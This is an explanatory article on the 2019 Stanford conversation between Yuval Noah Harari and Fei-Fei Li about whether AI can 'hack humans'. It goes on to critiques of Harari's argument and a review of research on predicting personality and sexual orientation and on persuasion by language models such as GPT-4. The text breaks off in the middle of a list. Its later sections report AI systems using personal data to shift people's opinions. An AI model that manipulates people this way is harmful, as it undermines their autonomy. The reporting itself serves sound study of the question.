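# Yuval Noah Harari and Fei-Fei Li on whether AI will hack humans (Stanford, 2019)

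## What was said at Stanford on 22 April 2019

On the evening of 22 April 2019, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li held a public conversation at Stanford University about artificial intelligence (AI) and human freedom. Harari argued that AI, combined with what biologists are learning about the brain, would make it possible to "hack humans", by which he meant building an algorithm that understands a person better than that person does and can therefore manipulate, enhance or replace them. Li shared some of his worry, but she thought the technology was far less capable than the public believed, and she was more troubled by faults in the systems already in use, such as bias.

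Three parts of Stanford hosted the event: the Humanities Center, the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, and the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (Stanford HAI), which Li co-directed. Stanford billed it as "The Coming AI Upheaval" on the event page, Stanford Humanities Center's *Yuval Noah Harari in Conversation with Fei-Fei Li*, and among the forthcoming events in a programme from the month before, Stanford HAI's *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Symposium*. Nicholas Thompson, editor-in-chief of Wired, moderated, but Stanford's pages do not list the magazine as a host. The public had claimed every advance ticket, according to McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society's *Yuval Noah Harari in Conversation with Fei-Fei Li, Moderated by Nicholas Thompson* (2019), and the audience filled all 1,705 seats of Memorial Auditorium.

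### The speakers and the new institute

Harari came to AI from history. He took his doctorate at Oxford in 2002 and specialised in world, medieval and military history, according to *Yuval Noah Harari*, a profile on Edge, a website for scientists and writers. In 2008, at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, he began turning the twenty lectures of an undergraduate course into the twenty chapters of *Sapiens*, as History News Network's *Yuval Noah Harari's History of Everyone, Ever* recounts. The book became an international bestseller, and *Homo Deus* and *21 Lessons for the 21st Century* followed. By 2019 he had met Emmanuel Macron and Angela Merkel, and he had given a keynote speech at Davos the year before, according to a biography from Yalta European Strategy, a Ukrainian policy forum.

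Li had helped to build the technology under discussion. She studied physics at Princeton and electrical engineering at Caltech, joined Stanford in 2009, and created ImageNet, a collection of millions of photographs that researchers used to train and compare image-recognition programs. She ran Stanford's AI Lab from 2013 to 2018 and spent the last part of that period on leave at Google as chief scientist for AI in its cloud division. The job drew her into a public row over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used Google's image-recognition software. Google retreated from the contract in June 2018 after its employees protested. BusinessLIVE's *Fei-Fei Li, Google's AI maven, returns to academia* (2018) reported that Li had praised the contract in internal emails but warned colleagues not to mention its AI component in case the public seized on the idea of "weaponised" AI. She was back at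 Stanford by autumn 2018.

Stanford HAI was five weeks old when Harari and Li spoke. Li and her co-director John Etchemendy, a philosopher and former Stanford provost, describe its founding in *Opening the Gate* (Stanford HAI, 2019). In the summer of 2016, in her driveway, Li told Etchemendy that the people building AI nearly all came from mathematics, computer science and engineering, and that very few were women or members of under-represented groups. Stanford had been bringing technology into the humanities, and Li wanted the humanities to inform technology as well.

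She called the result human-centred AI and set it out in March 2018 in a New York Times essay, which Google republished as *How to make AI that's good for people*. The programme had three goals: AI should reflect more of the depth of human intelligence, it should enhance people and not replace them, and concern for its effects on people should guide its development at every step. For the first goal, she gave the example of a captioning algorithm from her own lab that had described a photograph as a man riding a horse without detecting that both were bronze statues. She thought computer scientists would need cognitive science, psychology and even sociology to do better.

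The institute adopted these goals as its principles and opened on 18 March 2019 with 200 participating faculty from all seven of Stanford's schools, according to Adams in *Stanford University launches the Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*. It aimed to raise $1 billion. It immediately drew criticism for its lack of diversity, the problem that had moved Li to found it. Quartz's *Stanford’s new AI institute is inadvertently showcasing one of tech’s biggest problems* reported that of the 121 faculty members on its first list, more than 100 appeared to be white and most were men. A spokesperson conceded that the institute had "a long way to go". Etchemendy later said in Times Higher Education's *Stanford aims to keep its brainchild AI on straight and narrow* (2019) that a website glitch had mixed up the photographs and made the imbalance look worse than it was.

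Harari's hosts at the launch had their own concerns about technology. According to Axios' *AI's uneasy coming of age* (2019), Etchemendy told reporters that the internet's early builders had been "naive" about its dangers and that people working on AI should be "100 times more vigilant", and Li asked from the stage, "Can we have the good without the bad?"

### What Harari claimed

The Stanford Daily's *Fei-Fei Li and Yuval Noah Harari discuss humanizing artificial intelligence* (2019) quotes Harari telling the audience that the hype about AI was "just half the story". The other half was brain science and biology, and the link between the two gave "the ability to hack humans". The institute's own write-up, Stanford HAI's *The Historian and The Technologist* (2019), has the fullest version of his definition of hacking humans, in which he speaks of an algorithm "that understands me better than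 I understand myself".

That definition only requires the algorithm to understand a person better than the person understands themselves. Harari thinks people understand themselves badly, so the algorithm does not have to understand them completely, or even very well.

Harari used himself as an example, telling the audience that he had not realised he was gay until he was 21 (Lev-Ram, 2019, *When Artificial Intelligence Knows Too Much (or Too Little) About You*, Fortune). "I'm with myself 24 hours a day," he said, yet he thought an AI system could have worked it out sooner. He asked what it would mean to learn something so important about yourself from an algorithm, and what would happen if the algorithm shared the information with advertisers or an authoritarian regime but never with you. His story shows that an intelligent adult can miss a central fact about himself for years, but it does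 not establish whether any system of 2019, or of his youth, could have found that fact.

Harari drew two "potential dystopias" from the definition. In one, machines in today's liberal democracies have enough information about ordinary people to subtly control where they work, what they study, whom they date and how they vote. Harari connected this with surveillance capitalism, in which companies profit by collecting data on people's behaviour and using it to predict and steer them. People hand over more and more of their decisions without being forced, because the algorithm is, as he put it, "so much better than you". In the other dystopia, a totalitarian regime uses the same technology to monitor and control every aspect of life, around the clock. Harari called such a state a digital dictatorship.

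Accounts differ on how soon Harari expected this to happen. According to the Stanford HAI article, the abilities that concerned him were decades away, "if not centuries", and historians and philosophers naturally think on a longer timescale than technologists do. But The Stanford Daily quoted him speaking in the present tense about handing decisions to algorithms. The accounts can both be right if the weak form of hacking, in which a recommendation steers a choice, had already begun, while the strong form, which draws on detailed knowledge of the brain, was still far off. Harari's phrase covers both forms, which makes them easy to confuse.

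Harari was the more optimistic of the two about healthcare. "We are about to get the best healthcare in history," he predicted, and he said it would also be the cheapest, reaching billions of people through their phones. He saw no contradiction with the rest of his argument. A system that can read the body well enough to catch a disease early can also read it for other purposes. He described pointing out such dangers as his job as a historian, philosopher and social critic.

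According to Tech Brew's *The Historian, The Scientist, And The CEO*, Harari also predicted an AI arms race and said the United States and China, the two leaders in AI, would pull further ahead of everyone else. Li replied that collaboration across disciplines and borders could prevent this.

### How Li answered

Harari asked Li, "Is there anything human that is un-hackable?" She said the first word that came to her mind was "love", and asked whether love was hackable. After a short exchange about what love is, Li, speaking as a scientist, said of machines becoming conscious or having feelings of their own, "We are very, very, very far from that." She called the technology "still very nascent" and said she was worried partly by the "super-hyping of its capabilities".

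Of these two replies, only the one about immaturity addresses Harari's claim. A machine does not need to feel love, or anything else, to predict whom someone will fall for or to exploit the attachment afterwards. Hacking in Harari's sense requires only a good model of the person, so it does not matter how far machines are from consciousness. But if the systems of 2019 were as narrow as Li believed, they could not model anyone in the depth that the strong form of hacking needs, and the argument became one about the pace of progress. Li repeated that view in an interview published that November, New America's *AI and the future of work, policy and geopolitics* (2019), where she called the technology "very narrow" and complained that people both overrated and underrated it.

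Her other general answer was that every technology since fire had been a double-edged sword, able to improve life and work but also to bring perils. She said plenty of earlier inventions could have led to catastrophe in the hands of would-be totalitarians. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks danger is unique to AI. It is a weaker reply to Harari, who feared a tool that, unlike fire, learns about the person it is used on.

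Li replaced Harari's worries with ones the institute called "less dire but more concrete". "Machine learning system bias is a real thing," she told the audience. Machine learning programs pick up patterns from examples, including any prejudice the examples contain. She said she woke up every day worried about diversity and inclusion in AI, and she also considered privacy and job losses pressing. Her 2018 essay had named the same problems.

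In the New America interview, Li explained how she had come to rank them this way. Around 2014, she said, AI faced two crises. Prominent people were telling the press about Terminators and the doom of humanity. Meanwhile, she was the only woman on the faculty of Stanford's AI Lab, and women made up at most a tenth of the technical participants at the conferences she attended. She came to see the two crises as connected because designers' values go into the product, so anyone who fears what machines might do should look at who is designing them. In 2015 she and her former student Olga Russakovsky started a summer camp at Stanford for two dozen high school students, mainly to interest young women in AI, and it grew into the national organisation AI4ALL. On jobs, Li cited a McKinsey estimate that existing technology could automate about half of the tasks people do at work, and added that most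 jobs consist of many tasks.

Li's programme calls for joining neuroscience and psychology to AI, so that machines become more "empathetic" and more aware of context. She told her interviewer that a rescue robot would need to know where an injured person feels pain and what their emotional state is. Harari was warning about the same combination of brain science and computing, a tension that neither the institute's article nor the newspapers mentioned. Li and Harari differed less over the direction of research than over who would control the result, and whether the laboratory's good intentions would still guide how it was used elsewhere.

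### What they proposed to do

Li teased Harari that she was "very envious of philosophers" because they can raise questions and crises without having to answer them. He laughed, and both then offered some answers.

Li brought up explainable AI, meaning systems that can explain their decisions. Harari doubted that it was possible. He argued that the technologies had become too complex to explain, and that this complexity could itself undermine human autonomy and authority. If an algorithm refuses someone a loan, for example, that person needs to know the reasons to contest the decision. Harari made a similar remark about science in general, which he thought was "getting worse and worse" at explaining its findings to the public, with doubts about climate change as one result. He didn't blame the scientists, because the science itself was growing more complicated. If he was right, engineers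 could get a correct explanation from a machine and most people would still be unable to use it, a problem that better tools may not solve.

Harari and Li agreed about digital assistants. Harari wanted assistants like Amazon's Alexa and Apple's Siri that would serve the user and not a company's goals. Such an assistant would still have to know its user intimately, so the proposal accepts that an algorithm will understand people and tries to settle in advance whose interests it will serve.

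Li backed the idea and said that achieving it depended partly on keeping much of the research in universities, which she thought were better placed than companies to focus on the needs of ordinary citizens. She and Etchemendy had argued for university research at greater length the previous October, in Stanford HAI's *Introducing Stanford's Human-Centered AI Initiative* (2018). They wrote that human-centred AI would mean exploring uncertain ground with no promise of a commercial product, which universities do well, and gave the Large Hadron Collider, the Hubble telescope and the mapping of the human genome as examples. The argument is reasonable up to a point, but the institute itself had ties to industry. Its advisory council, as Adams listed it, included executives from Google and Microsoft and several venture capitalists, and the institute said it planned to work closely with companies.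 Universities also do not run consumer products for billions of people, so a company or a government would have to operate a loyal assistant designed on a campus, which would again raise the question of its loyalty.

Li's main recommendation was to involve people from more disciplines in AI. "We're not necessarily going to find the solution today," she said, and asked whether humanists, philosophers, historians, economists, legal scholars, neuroscientists and others could join in studying and developing it. She returned to the theme at the close of the evening and advised students to approach AI through a variety of traditional disciplines.

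Harari's simplest advice was for individuals, the old maxim "Know thyself." In plainer English, he told people to get to know themselves better "because now, you've got competition". Lev-Ram observed that this is easier said than done, as Harari's own story illustrates, since he had lived for 21 years without noticing something that mattered enormously to him. People who follow the advice have to rely on the faculty he had just described as weak, although by his comparative definition even a modest gain in self-knowledge would make them somewhat harder to hack. Behind the advice is his wider view that free will as most people imagine it does not exist, which has its own critics.

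### How the evening was reported

Four accounts appeared within about ten days, and they give different impressions of how far apart the speakers were. The Stanford HAI article came out the next day. In it, Scott Woolley described "two sharply different ways of looking at the future" but stressed that both speakers were enthusiastic about what AI could do for ordinary people and deeply concerned about misuse. There was real agreement. Harari praised AI's medical promise, Li said "absolutely we need to be concerned", and they wanted the same kind of assistant. But the institute was reporting on its own event and co-director, and it had a programme of dialogue between disciplines to promote. The article ends with Li welcoming the dialogue between "the humanist and the technologist" and asking for more of it.

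The Stanford Daily, the student newspaper, had a similar emphasis but not the same stake in the outcome. Shan Reddy's article made collaboration between computer scientists and the rest of the university a central theme, and opened and closed with Li's appeals for it. Harari's warnings filled the middle of the article, with little sign that anyone on stage disputed them.

Tech Brew, a technology newsletter, compared the evening with a conversation between Harari and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, which Zuckerberg released that Friday. It was one of a series he was holding that year as a personal challenge. According to Facebook's *A Conversation with Mark Zuckerberg and Yuval Noah Harari* (2019), the subjects included whether the internet connects or fragments society, and the danger of storing sensitive data in countries where governments can seize it. Zuckerberg gave a largely positive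 account of social media, and Harari answered that the platforms were fragmenting society, enriching a small elite and eroding independent thought. Li looks like a moderate beside the two men. The newsletter cast Harari as the philosopher who asks hard questions but "isn't in the driver's seat", Li as the pioneer who worries and resolves to build something better, and Zuckerberg as the executive for whom all is going well.

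Fortune's account adds the most to the argument. Lev-Ram noted that the speakers disagreed about how severe AI's harms could be, then asked about the opposite problem, systems that know too little about some people. The same week, she had heard Joy Buolamwini, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, speak about facial-recognition programs that fail more often on women and people of colour, and most often on women of colour. Buolamwini explained that the photographs used to train the programs and the benchmarks used to test them show mostly white men. This was the kind of problem Li worried about, but Buolamwini added that fixing the bias raises a new question, because an accurate system can go on a drone. "Do we want to live in a mass surveillance state?" she asked. A system that works better for everyone is also more useful to the regime in Harari's second dystopia, so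 it is hard to deal with Li's list of problems first and leave his for later.

Web searches turn up no scholarly response to the evening itself. Its early reception consists of this journalism and Stanford's own publicity.

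## Does the argument that humans can be hacked hold up?

Harari had already published the argument he made at Stanford, and he repeated it afterwards. His critics have responded to his books, essays and speeches rather than to the Stanford event. He gave the argument at length in a Guardian essay in September 2018 and in a speech at Davos in January 2020, which appears in the World Economic Forum's *Read Yuval Harari's blistering warning to Davos in full* (2020). The evolutionary biologist Jerry Coyne quoted and disputed the essay's main passages in *Is belief in free will dangerous?* (2018), a post on his blog, Why Evolution Is True. Together, the essay and the speech give an argument in six steps.

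1. Nobody chooses the causes of their own choices. Humans have a will, Harari wrote in the passages Coyne quotes, "but it isn't free", because genes, biochemistry, family background and national culture partly determine whom people marry and vote for.
2. Enough biological knowledge, computing power and data would expose those causes. Whoever had all three, he told Davos, could learn a person's politics, sexual preferences, mental weaknesses and "deepest fears and hopes".
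3. The knowledge does not have to be perfect, which Harari thinks impossible. Governments and companies only have to know people "a little better" than they know themselves.
4. A system with that much knowledge can predict what people will feel and decide, can manipulate it, and can eventually decide for them.
5. People come to rely on such systems, and authority passes from humans to algorithms.
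6. Those who believe in free will are the easiest to manipulate, because they assume that nobody could do it to them.

It is hard to deny that people's choices are partly caused by things they did not choose, such as their parents and first language. But partial causes allow only partial prediction, and even complete causation would not guarantee that anyone could make the prediction. A die obeys the laws of mechanics, yet gamblers cannot predict how it will land. Harari therefore also needs to show that someone could actually work out what moves people, and his case against free will does not show this.

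Harari relies instead on the modest standard of knowing people "a little better" than they know themselves. But how well anyone knows a person depends on the question. A supermarket with two years of receipts may estimate a customer's wine purchases for next month better than she would, while she knows that she is about to leave her husband and the supermarket doesn't. His standard therefore makes sense only for one question at a time. Companies have probably met it many times in that sense, mostly on questions of little importance. The alarming version requires a system to understand the fears and hopes he listed at Davos better than the person does.

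### The equation from Davos

At Davos Harari compressed his recipe into what he thought might be "the defining equation of life in the twenty-first century":

B × C × D = AHH

B stands for biological knowledge, C for computing power, D for data, and AHH for the ability to hack humans. AHH is also a pun on a cry of alarm.

Taken literally, Harari's equation means that a company with no biological knowledge could not hack anyone, however much data and computing power it had, because anything multiplied by zero is zero. That fits his explanation that the Gestapo and the KGB never managed it because nobody in their day had the biology or the computing power. It does not fit the examples he gave later in the same speech. He said billions of people already trust Facebook's algorithm to tell them what is new and Google's to tell them what is true, and let Netflix and Amazon tell them what to watch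 and buy. He presented this as the ability to hack humans already eroding their freedom, and he mentioned no biology in connection with it. These services can work from clicks, searches and purchases. If they do hack people, then hacking does not require biological knowledge, and the equation should not multiply the other factors by it.

Harari could answer that B was never zero, since the designers of a news feed know something about attention and craving. But card sharps know that much without any laboratory science, and in the Guardian essay Harari wrote that the main challenge to liberalism "emerges from the laboratories". He could also deny that recommending a film counts as hacking, but then he would lose his evidence that authority has begun to shift.

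A formula closer to his examples would be C × D × (1 + B). Without biological knowledge, it reduces to C × D, so a company could still gain some ability to hack people from their behaviour alone, and every gain in biological knowledge would multiply that ability. This also fits his remark at Stanford that biology was the other half of the story. Only measurement can show how large B's contribution is.

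The idea of multiplying biology by data has some merit. In Current Affairs' *The Dangerous Populist Science of Yuval Noah Harari*, neuroscientist and evolutionary biologist Darshana Narayanan accuses Harari of sacrificing science to sensationalism, but unintentionally supports this idea with an example. Scientists have linked low activity of a gene called MAO-A to aggression and violent crime. Yet children with low MAO-A activity who grow up in loving homes very often thrive, and people from extremely abusive homes often become violent whatever their genes. Narayanan uses the example against Harari's talk of redesigning humans through their genes, which it seriously weakens. But it also implies that a fact about someone's biology is of little use to a would-be hacker without data about that person's life.

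But none of the three quantities has a unit, so nobody could check whether doubling one doubles the result. The equation is a slogan for the idea that three growing resources strengthen one another. If predictions from behaviour alone succeeded, the equation would be wrong when read literally, but that idea could still be right.

### Predicting a choice, changing it and taking it over

In his fourth step, Harari moves from predicting decisions to manipulating them, and then to making them. Each move needs a further premise, but he treats each ability as if it grew out of the one before.

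A woman's friends may see long before she does that she will go back to a man who treats her badly, and still be unable to stop her. Predicting a choice requires only a reliable sign, but changing it requires a cause that the manipulator can control. Christian List, in *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, describes causes as factors that make a systematic difference, so that varying one while controlling for confounders changes the outcome. A company may have excellent signs of what its customers will do but control very few such causes.

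List, a philosopher, argues that the factors that most reliably make a difference to human action are often psychological, not neural. In his example, one taxi driver takes him to Victoria Station and another takes him to King's Cross the next day. Explaining in physical terms what the two trips have in common would be hopelessly complicated, but anyone can explain them by what each driver understood and intended. List is defending free will, and he doesn't mention that his example is awkward for Harari, since a passenger can send the taxi somewhere else just by naming another station. If beliefs and desires most reliably make a difference to behaviour, a manipulator may get further with words than with neuroscience.

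Changing a person's choice also doesn't always depend on understanding that person. Shops that put sweets beside the till sell more of them to customers they know nothing about. Narayanan thinks it "near impossible" for algorithms to predict accurately whom people will love, how they will do in a job or whether they will commit a crime. But she also thinks that surveillance capitalism, as Google, Facebook and others practise it, steers people's behaviour. Both can be true only if steering people takes much less insight than Harari supposes. So Narayanan rejects his account of how the machines work but shares much of his worry.

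Taking over a choice is different again, because it depends on authority. Harari's examples at Davos include an algorithm that refuses someone a loan and one that sets the central bank's interest rate. A bank can refuse a loan without understanding the applicant, because the money belongs to the bank, and setting an interest rate doesn't require hacking anyone. Algorithms can take over a choice without even predicting well. Narayanan wrote that companies had put millions of job applicants through screening algorithms with no peer-reviewed evidence that the algorithms could predict performance at work. She fears that people who believe Harari's claim that machines "know us far better than we know ourselves" will let such systems "gaslight" them. People can hand authority to a system they wrongly trust, even if it has no real insight into them, and Harari's warnings may add to that trust.

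Harari's most vivid example has the same gap. He asked the Davos audience to imagine North Korea in twenty years, with every citizen wearing a bracelet that tracks blood pressure, heart rate and brain activity. A man claps and smiles at the leader's speech, but the bracelet shows that he is angry, and the next day he is in the gulag. Narayanan, answering a version that Harari used during the pandemic, objects that nobody can infer an emotion from bodily measurements without context, since an old enemy, a new lover and a cup of coffee can all make the heart beat faster. This is a strong objection to the idea that the bracelet could read minds, though the regime would have some context, because it would know what speech the man was listening to. The objection is less reassuring about the danger, because a dictator who sends people to the gulag over bad readings can still terrify everyone else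 into obedience without understanding them.

### How much depends on free will

Coyne agrees with Harari that people lack libertarian free will, the ability to have chosen otherwise even if everything before the choice had been the same. He disagrees with nearly everything Harari builds on that. In his essay, Harari traces belief in free will to Christian theology, while Coyne suspects that natural selection produced it. Harari also holds that liberalism needs this belief, because free will supposedly makes the choices of voters and customers the final authority. Coyne replies that people can defend liberalism as a set of rules that trial and error has shown to produce good societies, and that even a nation of strict determinists could support it.

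Coyne is right on the logic, since a government that has to face elections may treat people better whether or not anything caused their votes. But his practical defence works only if votes carry some information about what voters need. If a manipulator could control the votes, election results would reflect the manipulator's wishes. Successful hacking would therefore threaten Coyne's liberalism as much as the kind of liberalism Harari describes.

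Coyne did not expect governments to succeed in engineering people's feelings. He denied that this was a clear and present danger, "even for this century", and fairly complained that Harari never explained how they would do it. Coyne guessed that they might use genetic engineering, or propaganda based on a better knowledge of the brain, but he gave no argument that either was impossible.

Harari's rejection of free will also makes it harder for him to explain what hacking would take away. If no choice is free and every choice has causes that nobody picked, a company that adds one more cause seems to change little. Compatibilists hold that a choice can be free even though it has causes, provided it comes from the person's own reasons and desires, so they can object to manipulation because it bypasses those reasons. Harari seems to rely on a similar idea. The Forward's *Yuval Noah Harari Thinks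 We Should Challenge Liberal Myths* said of his decision to criticise liberalism in print, "Free will didn't enter into it, but freedom did."

One version of the compatibilist answer, which List reports and finds too weak, holds that people choose freely when they endorse their choices. The well-known difficulty is that a sufficiently good manipulator would produce the endorsement along with the choice. Compatibilists can add that the endorsement must survive learning where it came from, so a man who still wants a car after learning how the advertisement worked on him has chosen it freely. That test seems reasonable for a car, but it is harder to apply to someone whose tastes a recommendation system has been shaping since childhood, because that person has no earlier tastes to compare with the current ones.

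List goes further than most compatibilists and argues that people have real alternatives open to them. He says particles may follow deterministic laws, but agents and their options exist at a higher level of description, just as unemployment exists without being part of quantum mechanics. Coyne dismissed this as "frankly dualist" in Why Evolution Is True's *Once more* (2019), and *Compatibilist Libertarianism*, a philosophical reply to List, argues that determinism among the particles would still close off the agent's alternatives. The dispute matters little to Harari's argument, because a company only needs to predict people's choices with good odds. List himself notes that having several options does not make them equally likely, so even people with free will in his sense could be fairly predictable.

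The philosopher Nick Zangwill, in *Yuval Harari on Human Rights and Biology* (2024), disputes a related claim in *Sapiens*, that liberal rights exist only in the collective imagination. Harari supports the claim by arguing that hormones, genes and synapses determine behaviour "rather than" free will. Zangwill objects to the words "rather than" because free will might consist of synapses, in which case finding them would not refute it. He thinks people act freely when they deliberate about reasons and act on the result, and he takes their discomfort at holding inconsistent beliefs as evidence that they do reason like this. He cautiously concludes that rights have a basis in human nature, and by rights he means that nobody may treat a person merely as a means to some goal.

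Zangwill needs more argument to get from having a capacity to having a right. Still, his account explains, as Harari's does not, why manipulation is wrong regardless of its results. It offers no protection against manipulation, however, because a person who cares about reasons can fall for bad ones. Salespeople have long used customers' wish to stay consistent with what they have already agreed to.

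Coyne called Harari's remaining claim, that believers in free will are the easiest to manipulate, "farfetched". A reader commenting under Coyne's post offered better support for it than Harari had, by quoting the psychologist John Bargh. According to Bargh, research by Tim Wilson and Nancy Brekke showed that people worry little about attempts to influence them because they think they are in nearly complete control of their judgments. For example, they assume negative campaign advertising doesn't affect them, so they take no precautions against it. But this overconfidence is different from a belief in free will, since a determinist can be just as sure that advertisements only work on other people. The Christian theologians whom Harari credits with the idea of free will also spent centuries warning believers about temptation, which suggests they didn't think the will was safe from outside influence.

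### Li's two replies

Li's reply that AI was "still very nascent" answers only part of Harari's argument. Harari's standard for hacking is low, and a crude machine can meet it by beating a person at a narrow task that the person does badly. Bathroom scales, for example, give their owner's weight more accurately than he could guess it. But at Davos Harari also said that some corporations and governments would soon be able to "systematically hack all the people", down to their fears and hopes. The low standard doesn't support this larger claim, and Li's reply was a good one against it for as long as AI stayed narrow.

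Li's comparison of AI with fire suggests that societies can learn to live with dangerous inventions. She explained her reasoning in PBS's *Fei-Fei Li* (2025), saying that when cars were killing people a century ago, the country introduced seat belts and speed limits rather than shutting down Ford or General Motors. She also said in a 2024 interview in Issues in Science and Technology, *AI Is a Tool, and Its Values Are Human Values*, that professional norms, laws and personal values all bind the people who develop AI, and that most of them would refuse to use it to make an illegal and harmful drug.

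The record with fire supports her only in part. Societies did learn to control it, but *The triumphs and failures of fire regulation*, a history from Britain's standards body, BSI, shows that they usually needed a catastrophe first. London got stone walls and wider roads after the Great Fire of 1666. The first rules on fire exits came after 186 people died in an Exeter theatre fire in 1887. Rules for factories, shops and hotels also followed fires in those places. The Rose and Crown Hotel in Saffron Walden had fire doors and alarms, but they did not work properly when it burned in 1969, and eleven people died. The law later required proof that such precautions were effective. The United States followed the same pattern, introducing new rules on exits and fireproofing after the Triangle Shirtwaist factory fire killed 146 people in New York in 1911 (UC Merced, 2023).

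Eighteen months before the Stanford event, the physicist Max Tegmark used Li's two examples to argue nearly the opposite. In NHPR's *How To Make AI The Best Thing To Happen To Us* (2017), he wrote that people made mistakes with fire and then invented the extinguisher, and made mistakes with cars and then invented the seat belt. He called learning from mistakes "an awful strategy" for nuclear weapons or superintelligent AI, where even one mistake would be too many. But most manipulation by companies does its harm gradually, and a society could correct it as it corrected theatres and hotels. A digital dictatorship is much closer to Tegmark's case, because the people who would have to correct the mistake would be living under it.

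Learning from fire also depended on everyone being able to see that something had burned. People may never find out that an algorithm has nudged them towards a purchase or a candidate, and no disaster follows to prompt a law. Li offers a partial answer, which is to model AI policy on the regulation of medicines rather than base it on talk of doom or utopia. She said in the 2024 interview that most people, herself included, do not know exactly how ibuprofen works but trust it because public and private bodies have studied and evaluated it. She wants the public sector to evaluate AI in the same way. A trial that compares groups of people can detect an influence that none of them noticed. Such a trial needs an independent body with access to the system, which a democracy can require but the ruler of a digital dictatorship would never allow.

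## Experiments on predicting, persuading and reading people

Researchers have separately tested the abilities that Harari calls hacking. Some have predicted personality or sexual orientation from online traces, others have run randomised trials of AI persuasion, and neuroscientists have decoded speech from recordings of brain activity. The evidence on persuasion is strongest because the largest trials compared tens of thousands of people with a control group.

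### Predicting what people are like

The best-known early work used Facebook Likes. According to *Toward Psychoinformatics*, a paper on computing methods in psychology, the psychologist Michal Kosinski and colleagues used the Likes of more than 58,000 people to predict sexuality, ethnicity and political attitudes in over 80% of cases. They predicted personality less well, with correlations of 0.29 to 0.43 between predicted and measured traits. A correlation of 0.40 means that the two share only 16% of their variation (0.40² = 0.16).

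In 2015 Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell published *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans*. *Authentic self-expression on social media is associated with greater subjective well-being*, a later study that reused their predictions for 9,327 people, describes the method. The researchers split the data into ten parts. For each part, they fitted a statistical model to the other nine and used it to predict how the people in that part had answered a personality questionnaire, so each model was tested only on people whose data had not been used to fit it.

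Agreement with participants' questionnaire answers cannot show that a program knows people better than they know themselves, because a program that matched every answer would have only the information in the questionnaire. Beating a participant's friends shows only that the program predicts the participant's answers better than the friends do. A fairer test of Harari's threshold would check both the program and the questionnaire against something else. Youyou and colleagues tried this, and the computer's judgments predicted some life outcomes better than the questionnaire did. But a questionnaire captures little of what people know about themselves. For example, people know whether they take drugs without inferring it from a personality score.

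Language models can do something similar without any training for the task. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) cites work by Peters and Matz in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 inferred people's personality traits from their Facebook posts. The inferred traits correlated with self-reports at 0.29 to 0.33. That is no more accurate than the old Likes study, though much easier to do. Both models are now several generations old, so current ones may be more accurate.

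Wang and Kosinski's study of faces comes closest to the story Harari told about himself. They took photographs from public profiles on a dating website and inferred each person's orientation from the sex of the partner they were looking for. PZwiki's *Deep Neural Networks can detect sexual orientation from faces* quotes the results. From one photograph per person, a program distinguished gay from heterosexual men in 81% of cases and gay from heterosexual women in 71%, while human judges managed 61% and 54%. With five photographs per person, the program reached 91% and 83%. These percentages are for choosing between two people, one gay and one straight, which is much easier than picking gay people out of a crowd.

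Critics disputed both the result and its explanation. Wang and Kosinski thought the result fitted a theory that hormones before birth shape both the face and sexuality. But Privacy International's *Questions continue about study claiming that AI can infer sexual orientation* reports a reanalysis in which a handful of yes-or-no questions about how people presented themselves did almost as well as the software. Leuner (2019), in *A Replication Study*, collected 20,910 new photographs from dating sites and got 68% for men and 77% for women. The Register (2019) reported that a program could still reach about 63% and 72% after he blurred the pictures heavily. This blurring removes most of the shape of a face, so the program must have relied a good deal on things like colour and brightness.

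*Gayface Data Replicability Problems*, a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, passed on a reanalysis of the files that Wang and Kosinski had shared from their study. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing, every score came out below 0.57, compared with 0.81 and 0.71 in the published abstract. The blogger had not checked the raw data. In *Author Note*, Kosinski and Wang answer critics by listing two successful replications with independent data, one of them Leuner's. Whatever went wrong with the shared files, Leuner's result is good evidence that dating photographs carry information about orientation, but poor evidence that faces do.

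None of these experiments tested whether a machine could have detected that Harari was gay before he knew it himself. The programs learned from the profiles of adults who knew whom they wanted to meet and had chosen photographs to attract those people. A teenager who has not realised he is gay has no such profile, and he may not show the same signs.

When a trait is rare, even an accurate test can flag more people without it than with it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5% of a group of 1,000 people have some trait, and that a test is right 80% of the time both for those who have it and for those who don't. The test flags 40 of the 50 people with the trait and wrongly flags 190 of the 950 without it. Only 40 of the 230 people flagged, about 17%, have the trait.

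An advertiser would find this test very useful, because 17% of the people it flags have the trait, more than three times the rate in the whole group, and a wasted advertisement costs almost nothing. A police force that used it to accuse individuals would be wrong about five times in six. It would need a far more accurate test. At 99% accuracy, about 84% of the people flagged would have the trait.

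### How much personal data adds to persuasion

Harari argues that power over a person comes from knowledge of that person. If he is right, messages tailored to what is known about each recipient should persuade much better than a good general argument.

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, recruited 900 Americans for ten-minute written debates on topics such as school uniforms. Each participant argued an assigned side against either another participant or OpenAI's GPT-4. Some opponents received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

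When GPT-4 had the personal facts, participants who debated it had 81.2% higher odds of moving closer to their opponent's view than those who debated a person without the facts. Without the facts, GPT-4 raised the odds by 21.9%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Human debaters who received the facts did no better than those who didn't.

The 81.2% combines two changes, from a human to GPT-4 and from no personal data to some, though *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) presents it as the gain from personalisation. Dividing one odds ratio by the other (1.812 / 1.219 ≈ 1.49) isolates the second change, a gain of about 49%. Salvi and colleagues first reported this gain as statistically significant, but in *Author Correction* (September 2026), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged a calculation error. The corrected 95% confidence interval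 runs from a 2.9% loss to a 127.6% gain, so their data are compatible both with personal facts adding nothing and with their more than doubling the odds.

A much larger experiment measured this more precisely. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults each talk with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of one of 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100. Models given no personal data in advance shifted opinion by an average of 8.5 points compared with a control group. Personal data added 0.43 points (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), a real effect but only about a twentieth as large.

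The researchers gave personalisation a fair chance. They tried three methods:

- They put the participant's initial opinion, and the participant's own explanation of it, into the model's instructions.
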